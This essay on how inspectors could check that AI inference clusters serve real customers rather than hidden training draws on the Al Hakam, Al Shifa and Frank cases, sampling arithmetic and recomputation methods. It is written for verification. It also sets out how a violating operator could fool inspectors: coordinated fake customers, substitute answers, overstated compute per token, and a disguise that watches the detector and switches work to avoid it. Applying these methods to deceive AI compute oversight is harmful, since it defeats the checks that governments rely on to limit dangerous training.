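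Suppose the operator declares that this cluster handles a quarter of all requests. If inspectors send 400 requests at random times from many accounts, about 100 should arrive there, and chance alone would rarely put the count below 83 or above 117. If only 20 arrived, the operator would have to explain why. Some explanations are innocent, such as a rule that sends each region's users to the nearest data centre.

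The right number of arrivals would support the declared routing but would be little evidence of who else uses the service. An operator that recognised the test accounts could also route their requests to produce that number. Inspectors could make the test requests harder to recognise by buying access through resellers or asking ordinary customers to send some of them.

Test purchases may not be possible for the most important models. Scher and Thiergart think states would probably keep their most advanced models for internal use and give the public weaker ones. They suggest giving an outside auditor access to a developer's employee accounts instead. This could show whether the internal model had changed, but it would provide no evidence of outside demand.

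### When one government could coordinate every customer

Scher and Thiergart doubt that know-your-customer rules would work between states at all, but they say so only briefly, in a note on registers of chip use, and don't explain why. Elsewhere, they consider whether inspectors could recognise a large training run by its size. They warn that a state could divide the run among many cloud customers, so inspectors should assume that one actor may be coordinating all of them.

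The same problem applies to inference. A government could tell ministries, universities and private firms to send requests, pay the bills and answer inspectors' questions. These would be real organisations with real records, so the operator might pass every check described above. The organisations would fail only the condition that customers decide for themselves whether to use the service, which is the hardest condition for an outsider to test. But their requests would still occupy some of the chips, which limits how much computing the government could hide.

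Ansari found none of 20 ways to govern inference adequate against a state-level operator, and rated 17 inadequate, including identity checks. The main reason was that a state can run models on its own machines, outside the commercial platforms that keep the records. That matters less if an agreement puts inspectors at every large cluster, although the inspectors would still depend on the operator for much of the customer data.

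Foreign customers are harder for a government to coordinate than domestic ones. A hospital in Brazil has no obvious reason to lie for another country's government, and Brazilian authorities could check its payments and records. This is good evidence, but only for the foreign part of the business. If 30% of a cluster's tokens go to customers in countries that help the inspectors, the other 70% could still come from customers under the government's influence. A hostile government could also set up companies abroad, so inspectors would have to check who owns the largest foreign customers.

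Each false customer adds people who might reveal the scheme. Suppose three people at each of 30 false firms know the truth, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of telling an inspector. The chance that at least one does so within a year is about 60%. If only ten people know, it is about 10%.

The real chance that someone blows the whistle could be much lower. Baker and colleagues caution that whistleblower programmes depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. A government could choose people it trusts, and a few employees could manage thousands of small accounts. Many participants might not know that anything was wrong, such as ministry staff who are told to use the national chatbot more often.

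Both replies are much stronger when a company is cheating without its government's help. The tax office can then share its records, domestic customers have less reason to lie, and employees can report a violation without fearing the state. A state-run service that sells only to public bodies is the hardest case, and inspectors there would have to rely mainly on evidence from the machines.

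## Three disputed claims of civil production or real customers

In the early 1990s, Iraq told the United Nations that a biological weapons plant made animal feed. Inspectors faced a government that controlled almost every domestic record and had staff, paperwork and a product to support its story. Two later disputes concerned a medicine factory in Sudan and an American start-up's customer list. None of the three cases involved AI, but in each one outsiders could compare a commercial claim with evidence the claimant did not control.

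### Al Hakam: an animal feed plant in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its biological weapons and created a special commission, UNSCOM, to check that it did. Iraq admitted only to a small research programme, with ten staff at Salman Pak. It described Al Hakam, a remote plant southwest of Baghdad, as a civil factory for single-cell protein, a feed supplement made from yeast or bacteria. It later said the plant also made a biological pesticide and a fertiliser.

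The first checks supported Iraq's claim. According to the *Twenty-first quarterly report* (2005) of UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, inspectors sampled the equipment in September 1991 and a laboratory found no trace of biological weapons. The plant also seemed to have too little protection against leaks for anyone to grow dangerous bacteria there safely. The inspectors noticed bunker-style buildings and air defences around the perimeter, but found no proof that the plant had ever made weapons.

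#### Comparing the imports with civil need

The most productive comparison involved growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (April 1995) compared what an Iraqi state purchasing office had imported in 1988 with what hospitals would normally need:

| | Normal hospital use | Imports in 1988 |
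|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Less than 200 kg a year, by Iraq's own figures | Nearly 39,000 kg |
| Packaging | 0.1 to 1 kg, because opened medium spoils quickly | Drums of 25 to 100 kg |
| Types | Many | A few, suitable for growing anthrax and botulinum, without the types hospitals use most |

Iraq said that the purchasing office had bought the medium for hospital laboratories and had ordered too much by mistake. The inspectors were therefore testing a second claim of civil use, separate from the claim that Al Hakam made animal feed.

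At 200 kg a year, the imports would have lasted the hospitals 195 years. The manufacturers guaranteed the medium for only four or five years, so the hospitals could have used about one tonne before it expired. Iraq's estimate of hospital use was imprecise and kept changing, but even if the true figure had been ten times higher, Iraq would still have bought almost 20 years' supply.

The inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing drums to regional hospitals, where rioters destroyed them along with the records after the war. By this account, none had gone to areas without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq had not sent replacements, although it still had plenty of the same medium in good condition.

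Other purchases contradicted the claim that there had been a single mistake. UNSCOM found evidence of more large packages bought in 1989 and 1990. Meanwhile, the health ministry kept ordering small amounts through its own import division. It bought two types by the kilogram only months after the purchasing office had imported 2¼ tonnes of them.

Iraq produced documents to show that a health ministry store had received the medium, but later admitted it had "recreated" them. It could not recreate records held abroad. According to JTA's *Israeli intelligence helped U.N. obtain Iraqi confession*, UNSCOM asked several governments in December 1994 about sales of biological materials, and Israel supplied copies of records for ten tons of medium from the British company Oxoid. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq List Censored to Protect the Innocent and the Helpful* names Oxoid and the Swiss company Fluka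 Chemie as the suppliers of the full 39 tons.

#### What the plant's design and output showed

Al Hakam's design did not fit a feed business. The plans included costly air filters for the animal house, but UNSCOM considered the filters unnecessary if the building held only animals for feeding trials. Iraq called the plant one of the largest of its kind in the world but could show no public announcement of it. It had also falsified the certificate for an imported fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, by naming a different site as the destination.

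UNMOVIC's *Compendium*, a technical history of Iraq's weapons programmes, reports that Al Hakam made only 6.5 tonnes of feed protein from brewery waste in 1994. Rihab Taha, a senior scientist at the plant, put the country's needs at 200,000 to 250,000 tonnes a year. Even the large fermenter that Iraq planned to install would have made about 500 tonnes a year. Al Hakam's fermenters were far smaller than 100,000 litres, and Richard Spertzel, who led UNSCOM's biological team, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze* that most feed producers would scoff at any fermenter below that size.

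Low output alone does not prove that a claim of civil production is a lie, because a new factory may start with a small pilot plant. Al Hakam's pesticide was a better test of the claim because it had buyers. The plant made 40 to 50 tonnes a year from 1993 to 1995 and sold most of it to Iraq's military industry commission, which resold it to the agriculture ministry. On paper, the pesticide was a real product with a regular customer, but both buyers belonged to the state.

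The farmers who were supposed to use the pesticide disliked it. They had to apply the powder by hand, one plant at a time, and it was so fine that it drifted away as dust. In June 1995, UNSCOM took samples and found that nearly all the bacteria lacked the gene for the toxin that kills insects.

Some of this evidence was weaker than it first appeared. Jonathan Tucker, one of the inspectors, told The Christian Science Monitor that such fine particles were undesirable in a pesticide but useful in a weapon. UNMOVIC later thought the particles were most likely so fine because of the clay Iraq mixed with the bacteria. It also suggested that the strain might have accidentally lost its toxin gene during production.

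#### How much credit the arithmetic deserves

UNSCOM tried to balance the equipment and growth medium in autumn 1994, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the Iraq war. This strengthened the suspicion that Al Hakam was a weapons plant. But in UNSCOM's *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (June 1995), the inspectors still claimed only a "high risk" that Iraq had used the materials to make weapons.

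On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced large quantities of two biological agents at Al Hakam, but denied putting them into weapons. UNMOVIC attributes this admission to pressure from inspectors who had information about the medium imports. Iraq's desire for the UN to lift sanctions also affected the timing. Its deputy prime minister had offered to deal with the biological question in late June if the prospects for lifting them looked good.

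Iraq made its larger admissions after General Hussein Kamel, who had been in charge of its weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in the second week of August. On 17 August, Iraq withdrew the declaration it had submitted two weeks earlier and admitted to filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. UNSCOM's October 1995 report to the Security Council describes this sequence. According to The Christian Science Monitor, Kamel confirmed the evidence about Al Hakam but added nothing new about the plant.

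The arithmetic was therefore a major reason for the first admission, but not for the later ones. It also did not identify two other production sites. One was a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Al Dawrah, which a foreign company had built for a genuine civil purpose. Inspectors had visited it repeatedly since 1991 and judged it legitimate. Iraq later declared that the plant's vaccine fermenters had made about 5,400 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin in roughly ten weeks, starting in November 1990.

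The inspectors also could not use the balance to work out how much Iraq had produced. Once Iraq knew which figure worried them, it submitted new accounts of how much it had produced and how much medium it had used. UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had adjusted these accounts to explain the missing 17 tonnes. In 1999, UNSCOM reported that it still could not draw up a balance for the biological programme because it had no firm figures for either side of it.

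Iraq admitted in 1995 that the feed project was a cover story, and demolished Al Hakam under UN supervision in 1996. The comparison between foreign sales records and hospital use was the hardest for Iraq to fake, because it could invent deliveries to its own hospitals and arrange sales between its own ministries, but could not change a supplier's invoices in another country. The same reasoning applies to unexplained compute, except that the inspectors started with what the state had bought and asked how much of it civil users could need.

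### Al Shifa: a medicine factory in Sudan

On 20 August 1998, the United States fired cruise missiles at the Al Shifa factory in Khartoum in response to al-Qaeda's bombings of two American embassies in East Africa. Sudan said the factory made medicines. American officials said it was linked to Osama bin Laden and to the production of VX, a nerve agent.

The main physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent working for the CIA had collected near the factory. American officials said it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX. They also cited contacts between people at the factory and Iraq's chemical weapons programme. At first, they said they knew of no commercial products from the site.

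Al Shifa made human and veterinary medicines that people could buy in Sudan. Sudanese officials said it supplied more than half of the country's medicines, although estimates varied. It also had a contract worth about $199,000 to supply veterinary medicine to Iraq. The UN committee that oversaw sanctions on Iraq, which included the United States, had approved this contract earlier in 1998.

American officials later accepted that the factory made medicines. This did not refute their main claim, because a medicine factory could also have made or stored a chemical for weapons. Al Dawrah had done something similar. But the products and the contract contradicted the idea that the site had no commercial business, and officials could have checked both without entering the building.

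The soil evidence is still disputed. After the strike, an American chemist tested samples from the site for the factory's owner, Salah Idris, and found no EMPTA. But Idris had paid for the tests, which came months after an explosion and fire. The original result came from a secret sample that outsiders could not retest. The United States opposed a UN investigation. In 1999, it unfroze Idris's assets but did not concede that the target was wrong.

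The 9/11 Commission noted in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. Senior Clinton administration officials still defended the decision. The known facts make the public case for destroying the factory look weak, but they don't rule out that someone handled EMPTA at or near it.

UN inspectors in Iraq adopted a better procedure for samples after a dispute over traces of VX on missile fragments. UNMOVIC required at least two outside laboratories to analyse each sample, gave one portion to Iraq and kept another for reference. If the soil from Al Shifa had been handled in a similar way, Sudan could at least have challenged the result by testing the same material.

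The strike killed a night watchman and destroyed an important source of medicine in a poor country. Some observers have estimated that thousands died because they could not get treatment, but no reliable count exists. The hardest evidence for the factory to fake would have been its ordinary business, especially the medicines other people already had and the contract in the UN's files. An inspector who receives one alarming result about a data centre should look for the equivalent customer records before recommending a penalty.

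### Frank: a student-aid company in the United States

Frank was a start-up that helped American students apply for financial aid. JPMorgan Chase bought it in September 2021 for $175 million, mainly to reach its young customers. Frank's founder, Charlie Javice, told the bank that 4.25 million people had created accounts. According to federal prosecutors, the true number was below 300,000, so Frank had invented about 93% of its claimed customers.

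The bank asked for proof before the sale. According to its 2022 lawsuit, Javice first objected to sharing the customer list, citing privacy. Javice then asked Frank's head of engineering to create artificial customer data, and the engineer refused. An outside data science professor produced the data instead, for $18,000.

JPMorgan and Frank agreed that another company would check the list, so that the bank would not see personal details before the sale. That company confirmed that the file had more than four million entries and information in the expected fields. It did not contact the people listed or check that they had used Frank. The false list passed because the test measured only the file's size and format, which a program could easily reproduce.

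Frank also prepared for the bank to write to its new customers. Frank bought data on about 4.5 million real students from a marketing company for $105,000. When JPMorgan asked for the customer list after the sale, it received data of this kind. Most of the people on this second list were real, but they had never been Frank's customers.

In January 2022, the bank sent a test mailing to about 400,000 addresses. The lawsuit compares the results with the bank's usual rates:

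| | Usual rate | Frank's list |
|---|---|---|
| Emails delivered | 99% | 28% |
| Delivered emails opened | 30% | 1.1% |

By these figures, about 1,200 people opened the message, compared with the almost 119,000 expected at the bank's usual rates. The bank investigated, found emails about the artificial data on Frank's systems, and sued. As at Al Hakam, the comparison raised a suspicion that other evidence later confirmed.

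Javice's lawyers argued that the bank knew the larger figure counted website visitors and regretted the purchase for other reasons. A jury rejected this defence and convicted Javice of fraud in March 2025, and a judge later sentenced her to just over seven years in prison. The argument still shows why a declaration has to define "customer" before anyone counts customers, because the numbers of website visitors and account holders can differ by millions.

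A much smaller mailing, to 100 addresses chosen at random, would have been enough, because the bank would have expected about 99 deliveries from a normal list and 28 from Frank's. The checking company could have sent the messages before the sale without showing the bank any names. Frank could buy names and addresses cheaply, but it could not easily make thousands of strangers behave like people who knew the company.

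### Where the comparison with inference fails

Growth medium is a physical material that someone has to make, sell and ship, so inspectors in 1995 could still count drums from 1988 and ask foreign suppliers about them. An operator can generate traffic in software on its own machines, without an outside supplier or leftover stock. If nobody recorded the traffic as it crossed the boundary, an inspector arriving seven years later will have nothing comparable to count.

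Computing does have physical inputs, mainly chips and electricity, but their purpose is harder to infer than that of Iraq's purchases. Iraq bought growth medium in types and drum sizes that suggested large-scale production of bacteria. A sales record for 10,000 chips is consistent with either inference or training.

The numbers are also much less clear for AI inference. Iraq had bought 195 times as much growth medium as its hospitals used in a year, and no reasonable correction could have closed that gap. In the DeepSeek example, a benchmark left about a third of the computing unexplained, even though nobody suspected the service. The number of tests hospitals carry out also limits how much growth medium they need. Demand for AI has no obvious limit of this kind, so an operator could plausibly say that its customers wanted ten times as many tokens as last year.

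Frank's false customers were easy to expose because they did nothing. The fraud required only a customer list, so nobody had faked any use of the service. An operator trying to explain a busy cluster would have to generate requests anyway, and could assign them to false accounts set up to log in every day and answer email. Inspectors who sent a mailing like JPMorgan's might find nothing wrong with such accounts, so they would still have to match the traffic with customers' own records.

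## What simulated traffic would have to reproduce, and what it would cost

An operator with too few real customers could try to make up the difference with simulated traffic. Some kinds use almost no computing, but inspectors would notice them as soon as they opened a sample of the records. The most convincing kind uses as much computing as real customers would, which defeats much of its purpose if the operator wants the chips for training.

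### Three grades of simulated traffic

The crudest simulation sends random data in the right volume. A cheap network card can send as much data as 256 busy chips, so this costs almost nothing and leaves the whole cluster free. It would pass any test that only counts bytes, and might even pass one that tries to recognise the model from encrypted traffic. Pouryousef and colleagues' classifier, for example, would assign one of its known models to traffic that no model produced. But the secure facility could not turn random data into requests and answers, so one challenge to the gateway's hashes would probably expose the simulation.

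A better simulation pairs plausible requests with answers that the declared model did not generate, perhaps from a smaller model or stored text. The computing needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of weights the model uses, so a model a tenth of the size needs about a tenth of the computing. If the operator declares that 8,000 chips serve a large model, the smaller one could generate as many tokens on about 800 chips, leaving 7,200 free. At the training speed assumed earlier, those 7,200 chips would finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 39 hours.

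The most convincing simulation has invented requests that the declared model really answers. The computing is genuine, and only the customers are false.

| Simulated traffic | Computing it needs | Tests it could pass | Test it would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless data | Almost none | Byte counts | Opening a sample of the records |
| Plausible requests with substitute answers | As little as the substitute allows | Byte and token counts, timing, a reading of the text | Recomputation |
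| Invented requests with genuine answers | As much as real customers would use | All of the above, and recomputation | Comparison with outsiders' records |

### Why convincing traffic uses up the chips

Simulating user requests should not free a large part of the cluster for training. If the declared model answers an invented request, the chips running it cannot train during that time. If the operator generates the answer in a way that uses less compute, inspectors can expose the mismatch by recomputing a random sample of answers.

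Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips, the agreement tolerates 5% unexplained compute, and real customers keep 6,000 chips busy. To hide training on 500 chips, the operator would need to keep the other 3,500 busy with invented requests. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price in the DeepSeek example, those 3,500 chips would cost $168,000 a day, seven times the $24,000 cost of the 500 chips used for training.

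A government might still simulate traffic, because 500 chips are enough for a serious violation under the draft agreement. But it could not free a larger share of the cluster for training by simulating more requests.

The argument also assumes the answers are useless to the operator. If they help train another model, the fifth premise fails, and checking the answers more carefully would not solve that.

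Recomputation also doesn't show when or where the chips did the work. An answer the declared model generated last year or in another building would still match. Inspectors could look for repeated answers, and the gateway would record any answers that arrived from outside. Cankaya's system overview suggests a further defence: as the model runs, the operator combines its internal values with unpredictable data from the inspector, so the evidence could not be prepared in advance. The overview reports no test of this idea.

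### How many records inspectors need to check

The formula for sampling customers also works for records. If a share *p* is false and inspectors check *k* at random:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If the operator used substitute answers for 30% of its requests to free about 30% of its chips, twenty checks would have a more than 99.9% chance of exposing this. If it misreported only 0.1% of requests, inspectors would need the 3,200 checks mentioned earlier for a 96% chance. But 0.1% of a 100,000-chip cluster is only 100 chips, which would take almost four months to perform 10^24 FLOP.

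Checks that find nothing also put a limit on the share of records that could be false. According to Cankaya's overview, after 100 such checks, inspectors can be 95% confident that the share is less than about 3%. A thousand clean checks lower that limit to 0.3%, and 10,000 to 0.03%.

Inspectors can spread the checks over time. A hundred checks a month would have less than a 10% chance of finding 0.1% misreporting in any one month, but about a 70% chance over a year. If inspectors draw the records at random, the results are independent, unlike those of repeated passes on a timing test. Cankaya assumes the operator cheats only when it expects to stay hidden, so even a moderate chance of detection may deter it if the penalty is severe.

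#### Random by what measure?

The formula works only if the operator cannot predict which records inspectors will choose. The hashing gateway helps because it makes the operator commit to every record before the draw. The draw also has to be weighted by the computing each record used, since *p* would otherwise be a share of records rather than of computing.

How requests are chosen for checking matters when reasoning is hidden. Suppose the operator attributes 30% of its computing to very long reasoning on 1% of requests. If that reasoning never happened, checking 20 randomly chosen requests would find a false one only 18% of the time. Choosing requests by volume of data might do no better, because the answers sent to users were short.

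Inspectors could instead randomly select requests in proportion to the computing the operator claims for each, so larger false claims would be more likely to be checked. Each selection would then have a 30% chance of being a false request, and 20 checks would almost certainly find one.

#### Missing and incomplete records

A single hash may cover only part of an answer, so Cankaya suggests that inspectors challenge a run of hashes long enough to include complete requests, or that the operator supply an index showing which hashes belong to which request. Inspectors do not have to trust the index, because the secure facility can check it against the data.

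If the operator cannot produce the data, or the data do not match the hash, Cankaya treats this as an outright failure. Without this strict rule, an operator could discard incriminating records and claim to have lost them. Honest operators would need backups, since a disk failure could otherwise make them fail the check.

Unfinished answers are harder to judge because hardware failures normally interrupt some requests. Cankaya and colleagues use figures from Meta to estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. Inspectors would therefore have to look for an unusual number of interrupted requests.

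### Whether inspectors can reproduce the answers

The sampling formula also assumes that every false record fails its check and every honest one passes. But the same model can give different text when run twice on the same input, so an honest record may fail. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model answered the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even with random choice switched off.

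The differences come from rounding. A chip rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. Usually this has no visible effect, but when two possible next tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model outputs. The rest of the answer may then be completely different.

#### Checking tokens with the same random seed

DiFR checks an answer position by position instead of comparing two complete answers. The inspector feeds the recorded request and answer into a trusted copy of the model, which calculates what it would have generated at each position given the recorded text before it, so an early difference does not invalidate the comparison at later positions. The inspector also uses the operator's random seed, the starting number from which software generates its random choices.

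With the same seed, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Where they differed, usually only two or three tokens were possible. DiFR scores each mismatch by how much higher the trusted model rated its own token, then averages the scores. A token that the trusted model would have been very unlikely to produce therefore counts far more than a near tie.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), collecting about a million tokens for each setting. They made four deliberate changes, two of which involved storing numbers with less precision. These two matter most here, because a secretly compressed model can be cheaper to run:

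- With the weights compressed to four bits each, 300 tokens were enough to detect the change almost perfectly.
- With only the model's working memory compressed, to eight bits, the method typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

The researchers measured detection with false alarms limited to 1%. The default score could not reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of one model's answers when the honest comparison included several types of hardware. That failure is less worrying here, because making answers more random frees no chips. The four changes did not include a switch to a completely different model, but a much smaller model would presumably be easier to detect than a compressed copy of the right one.

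The method adds no work for the operator beyond using known seeds. Checking an answer is also often three to five times as fast as writing it, because the trusted model reads the whole text at once. But inspectors need the model's weights and the exact method the operator uses to choose tokens. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up answers, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them.

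They also developed a version that compares fingerprints of the model's internal values and needs only two tokens to detect four-bit compression. Fingerprints show only that the model processed the text, not that it generated it. Because processing text is much faster than generating it, inspectors who relied on fingerprints alone could overestimate the operator's computing by several times.

#### Matching every bit

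A false alarm rate of 1% is too high for the largest samples. At that rate, an honest service would fail about 32 of 3,200 checks. Misreporting 0.1% of the records would add only about three failures, which inspectors could easily miss. Longer answers and stricter thresholds would help, but an exact match would be better.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of the apparent randomness disappears if the operator records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model is divided among chips, and the batch size (the number of requests a machine processes together). Only the batch size normally changes while the service runs, and recording it takes one number per step.

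With these details fixed, repeated runs gave identical results unless the software let parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order. Some methods of unpacking compressed weights do this, and it affected Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the models Cankaya tested.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors. In tests on four types of Nvidia chip, it exactly reproduced one of the two main parts of a model's layers. For the other, more complex part, it matched all 71 million values compared. The program covers a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. It does not yet handle the mixture-of-experts design that most leading models use, but Cankaya expects that adding it will require no new kinds of arithmetic.

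The costs look manageable:

- Recording the batch size adds almost nothing. An earlier approach, which made results independent of batch size, reduced the number of tokens per second by about 20%. DeepSeek reports minimal overhead from a newer version in its V4 model.
- Checking 3,200 requests a day, each with 6,000 tokens, would need about three server processors for the basic arithmetic. Cankaya expects the imitation of rounding to multiply this by at least ten. The model in this estimate uses 100 billion parameters for each token.
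- Checking 32,000 much longer requests a day would need about 275 processors before the same multiplication.

Exact matching can also reveal requests that an operator left out of its records, because adding a request to a batch often changes the rounding. But in some tests, batches of four and five requests gave the same result, and batch size had no visible effect when the model was reading inputs of more than about 4,000 tokens. Software like DeepSeek's, which keeps batch size from affecting results, would make answers easier to reproduce but would make this check for missing requests impossible. An agreement might therefore need to specify which software operators may use.

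### Genuine answers that cost less than declared

The most serious gap in the dilemma is that every answer can be genuine while the operator overstates how much computing each one needs. Suppose it declares that a server can write 10,000 tokens per second, but the true figure is 15,000. The service would then need only two-thirds of the declared machine time:

free share = 1 − (true machine time per token ÷ declared machine time per token)

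If 8,000 chips supposedly serve customers, about 2,670 of them are free for other work and could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in less than four and a half days. Random sampling would not detect this, even with 20 million checks, because the records contain no false answers.

This gap is also larger than the others. Sampling can limit false answers to a fraction of a percent, but the benchmark comparison for DeepSeek left about a third of an apparently honest service unexplained. The operator could exploit this gap without simulating traffic, by serving real, paying customers and training on the spare chips.

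A zero-knowledge proof could show that an answer came from a particular set of weights without revealing them, so the operator would not have to expose its model to the secure facility. But *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that such a proof does not establish how much computing the operator used, because a model can take much less computing to run than its declared size suggests. Inspectors who can examine the weights in a secure facility have a better chance of noticing such a model.

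It is also unclear how much computing time such proofs would take. Cankaya's overview estimates that one chip could prove about 108 answers a day for a 13-billion-parameter model. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate, based on nearly the same measurements, of about 18 days for a single 2,000-token answer. Cankaya assumes that one proof covers the whole answer, while the other estimate includes a separate proof for every token.

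#### How independent benchmarks narrow the gap

Inspectors can limit overstatement by benchmarking the declared model themselves with the best software they can find. If their server generates 15,000 tokens per second, an operator that declares 10,000 has to explain the difference. The benchmark won't reveal any speed advantage that the operator's private software has over the inspectors'. If the operator's software is 10% faster, about 9% of the machine time is left for other work.

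An operator could also blame a low speed on one of the innocent causes in DeepSeek's case. Baker and colleagues consider an operator that claims to run each server at a slow setting but actually uses one that does twice as much work. They suggest requiring operators to use settings close to the most efficient available. This would make the false claim less useful, though it may force some honest services to change how they run.

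Bit-exact recomputation could make the comparison fairer. Batch size has a large effect on speed, and the rounding differences that complicate recomputation can help confirm which batch sizes the service used. Inspectors could then run their benchmark with those batch sizes and the service's own software, instead of choosing conditions that favour one side. Cankaya's overview proposes something similar called "resource accounting", which compares a simulation of how busy the hardware should be with the tokens the hardware produced. It describes the work on this as unpublished, so for now there is no published measurement of how accurate the improved comparison would be.

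Benchmarks would still not show what a chip was doing between steps. Power measurements could help, but Kimpson and colleagues found that these measurements need to be combined with other evidence. The researchers' calculation assumes that the declared work ran, which a power meter cannot confirm. Recomputation could supply much of that other evidence.

If inspectors also measured how much energy the declared work needs, the worst case would fall from 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity to 0.34 times. This reduction would require a secure reading of clock speed, which no method yet provides. Without that reading, the worst case would stay at about the full capacity.

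In their experiment, the tests that hid the most computing used only about a fifth of the chip's capacity for declared work. When declared work fills a chip, the calculated limit on hidden work falls to zero because no time is left for anything else. Overstating the computing needed per token makes a partly idle chip look full.

### Passing every test at once

Invented requests could pass volume, timing and content tests at the same time if the declared model actually answered them. The answers would have the right number of bytes and tokens because that model wrote them. A generator like the one Xiang and colleagues built could supply realistic arrival times, and language models can write believable requests.

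If DeepSeek's model had to write all the new input for the day covered by its published figures, the service would need about 208 more servers at the model's average speed, almost doubling its size. Using a smaller model or copied documents would cost much less, but inspectors could search for the copied text. Follow-up questions would also have to fit the model's actual answers, so the operator could not prepare every conversation in advance.

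A realistic daily cycle has the opposite effect, because it gives the operator a reason to leave chips unused at night. In the earlier example, where demand varies between 0.4 and 1.6, average demand is 62.5% of the peak. Inspectors would need to confirm that the rest of the cluster was idle, whether or not the customers were real.

Cankaya points out that inspectors can re-examine saved records with better software, so a violator simulating traffic would have to anticipate tests that do not exist yet. A detector written two years later might reveal an obvious pattern in traffic that looked convincing when it was recorded.

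Outsiders' records are the hardest part to simulate because the operator does not write them. Inspectors can search customers' logs for the same requests that were randomly drawn for recomputation, so an invented request has to pass both checks. The operator can generate another million requests by using more chips, but each large fake customer also needs a history, a source of money and people willing to vouch for it. Inspectors lose most of this advantage if one government coordinates all the customers.

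### No direct test of simulated customers

No one appears to have published an experiment in which one team simulates an AI service's customers and another tries to detect the simulation. The claim that outsiders' records would expose such a simulation therefore rests on reasoning and on cases from other fields, such as Al Hakam and Frank. The recomputation methods have better support, but the researchers tested them on individual models, not on a whole service run by a dishonest operator.

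The closest contests involve disguised training. Rahman and Tajdari ran four rounds of inventing new disguises and then trying to detect them from the chips' own readings. One disguise ran a copy of the detector and switched to other work whenever the estimated probability of training reached 30%. An operator that knew the inspectors' traffic tests could adjust its requests similarly, which is a good reason to keep some tests unpredictable.

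*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tested four disguises against a detector that uses physical signals. One mixed training steps with decoy inference. This is closer to a false service, but the decoy only had to change the machines' signals, not resemble the requests of thousands of customers.

*Inference-Layer Security* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts user sessions into normal use and eight kinds of abuse, including bot farms. It examines whole sessions because a single request reveals very little, and it treats regular gaps between requests as a sign of a bot. The classifier is meant for a provider that wants to find fake users. In an inspection, the provider might be creating the fake users itself, and it would have complete control over their timing and could see how its real customers behave.

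A direct test would need real and simulated customers on the same service, with inspectors who did not know which were which. Amodo's planned rack of H200 chips could provide the network taps and recomputation. The researchers would also have to recruit independent customers who kept their own logs, and measure how often those honest customers failed the checks.

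## Honest services that would fail and training that would pass

An operator can fail a test of its customer traffic without breaking any rule, because some legitimate sites have few outside customers and others cannot say who their customers are. Wrongly passing an operator is harder to correct. A site that truthfully reports running inference all day may be producing material for a forbidden training run elsewhere, which would contradict the fifth premise, that computing for customers does not further such training.

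### Honest sites with little outside traffic

A new data centre often receives its chips in large blocks, while its customers arrive gradually. Suppose a service opens with 10,000 chips, its customers need 1,000 of them, and demand doubles every three months. It would have 90% of its chips to spare at the start, 60% after six months and 20% after nine. If inspectors allowed at most 5% of compute to be unexplained, the service would fail the check for most of its first year.

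One remedy is to switch off the chips that inspectors cannot verify and check continuously that they stay off, as Koopmanschap and Barten describe. This would be only a small burden on a new service, since it could switch on another block of chips whenever demand required it.

The same remedy works poorly for a backup site, which is supposed to take over quickly when another site fails. It can't do that if its chips are off and no model is loaded. The operator could keep a few racks running and accept a slower recovery for the rest.

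A site can also lose its traffic for ordinary business reasons. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic uses to distribute its work among several cloud companies and types of chip, partly to keep costs down. With such software, a change in price could leave one site nearly idle and another full. The company's total traffic would still match its declaration, so inspectors should add up the traffic at all the sites before they treat a nearly idle one as suspicious.

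A provider with classified customers has the opposite problem. It may have plenty of outside demand, but it can't let inspectors call an intelligence agency or read its requests. If 10% of a 100,000-chip cluster were exempt for this work, those 10,000 chips could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day. Putting classified work in a separate building with a fixed number of chips, and relying there on measurements of the machines, would probably be safer.

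The most common difficult case may be a laboratory whose own agents are its largest user. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues used OpenAI's records to show that the company's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, doubling about every five weeks. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found a similar rate by valuing researchers' use of coding agents at the prices outside customers pay.

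Growth this fast would quickly make a declaration out of date. An operator might declare its internal use every 90 days, the same interval as for the chip register in the draft agreement. If that use doubled every month, it would be eight times the declared figure by the next update. A laboratory whose agents occupied 5% of its chips in January would need 40% for them in April, unless it found a more efficient way to run them.

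### How AI companies divide their computing

Recent figures suggest that customers often use less than half of an AI company's computing. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between customers and research in 2025. Epoch AI has also collected reported figures for OpenAI in 2024 and for spending by three other developers in 2025, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

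| Company and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4 billion | $1.8 billion | 31% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
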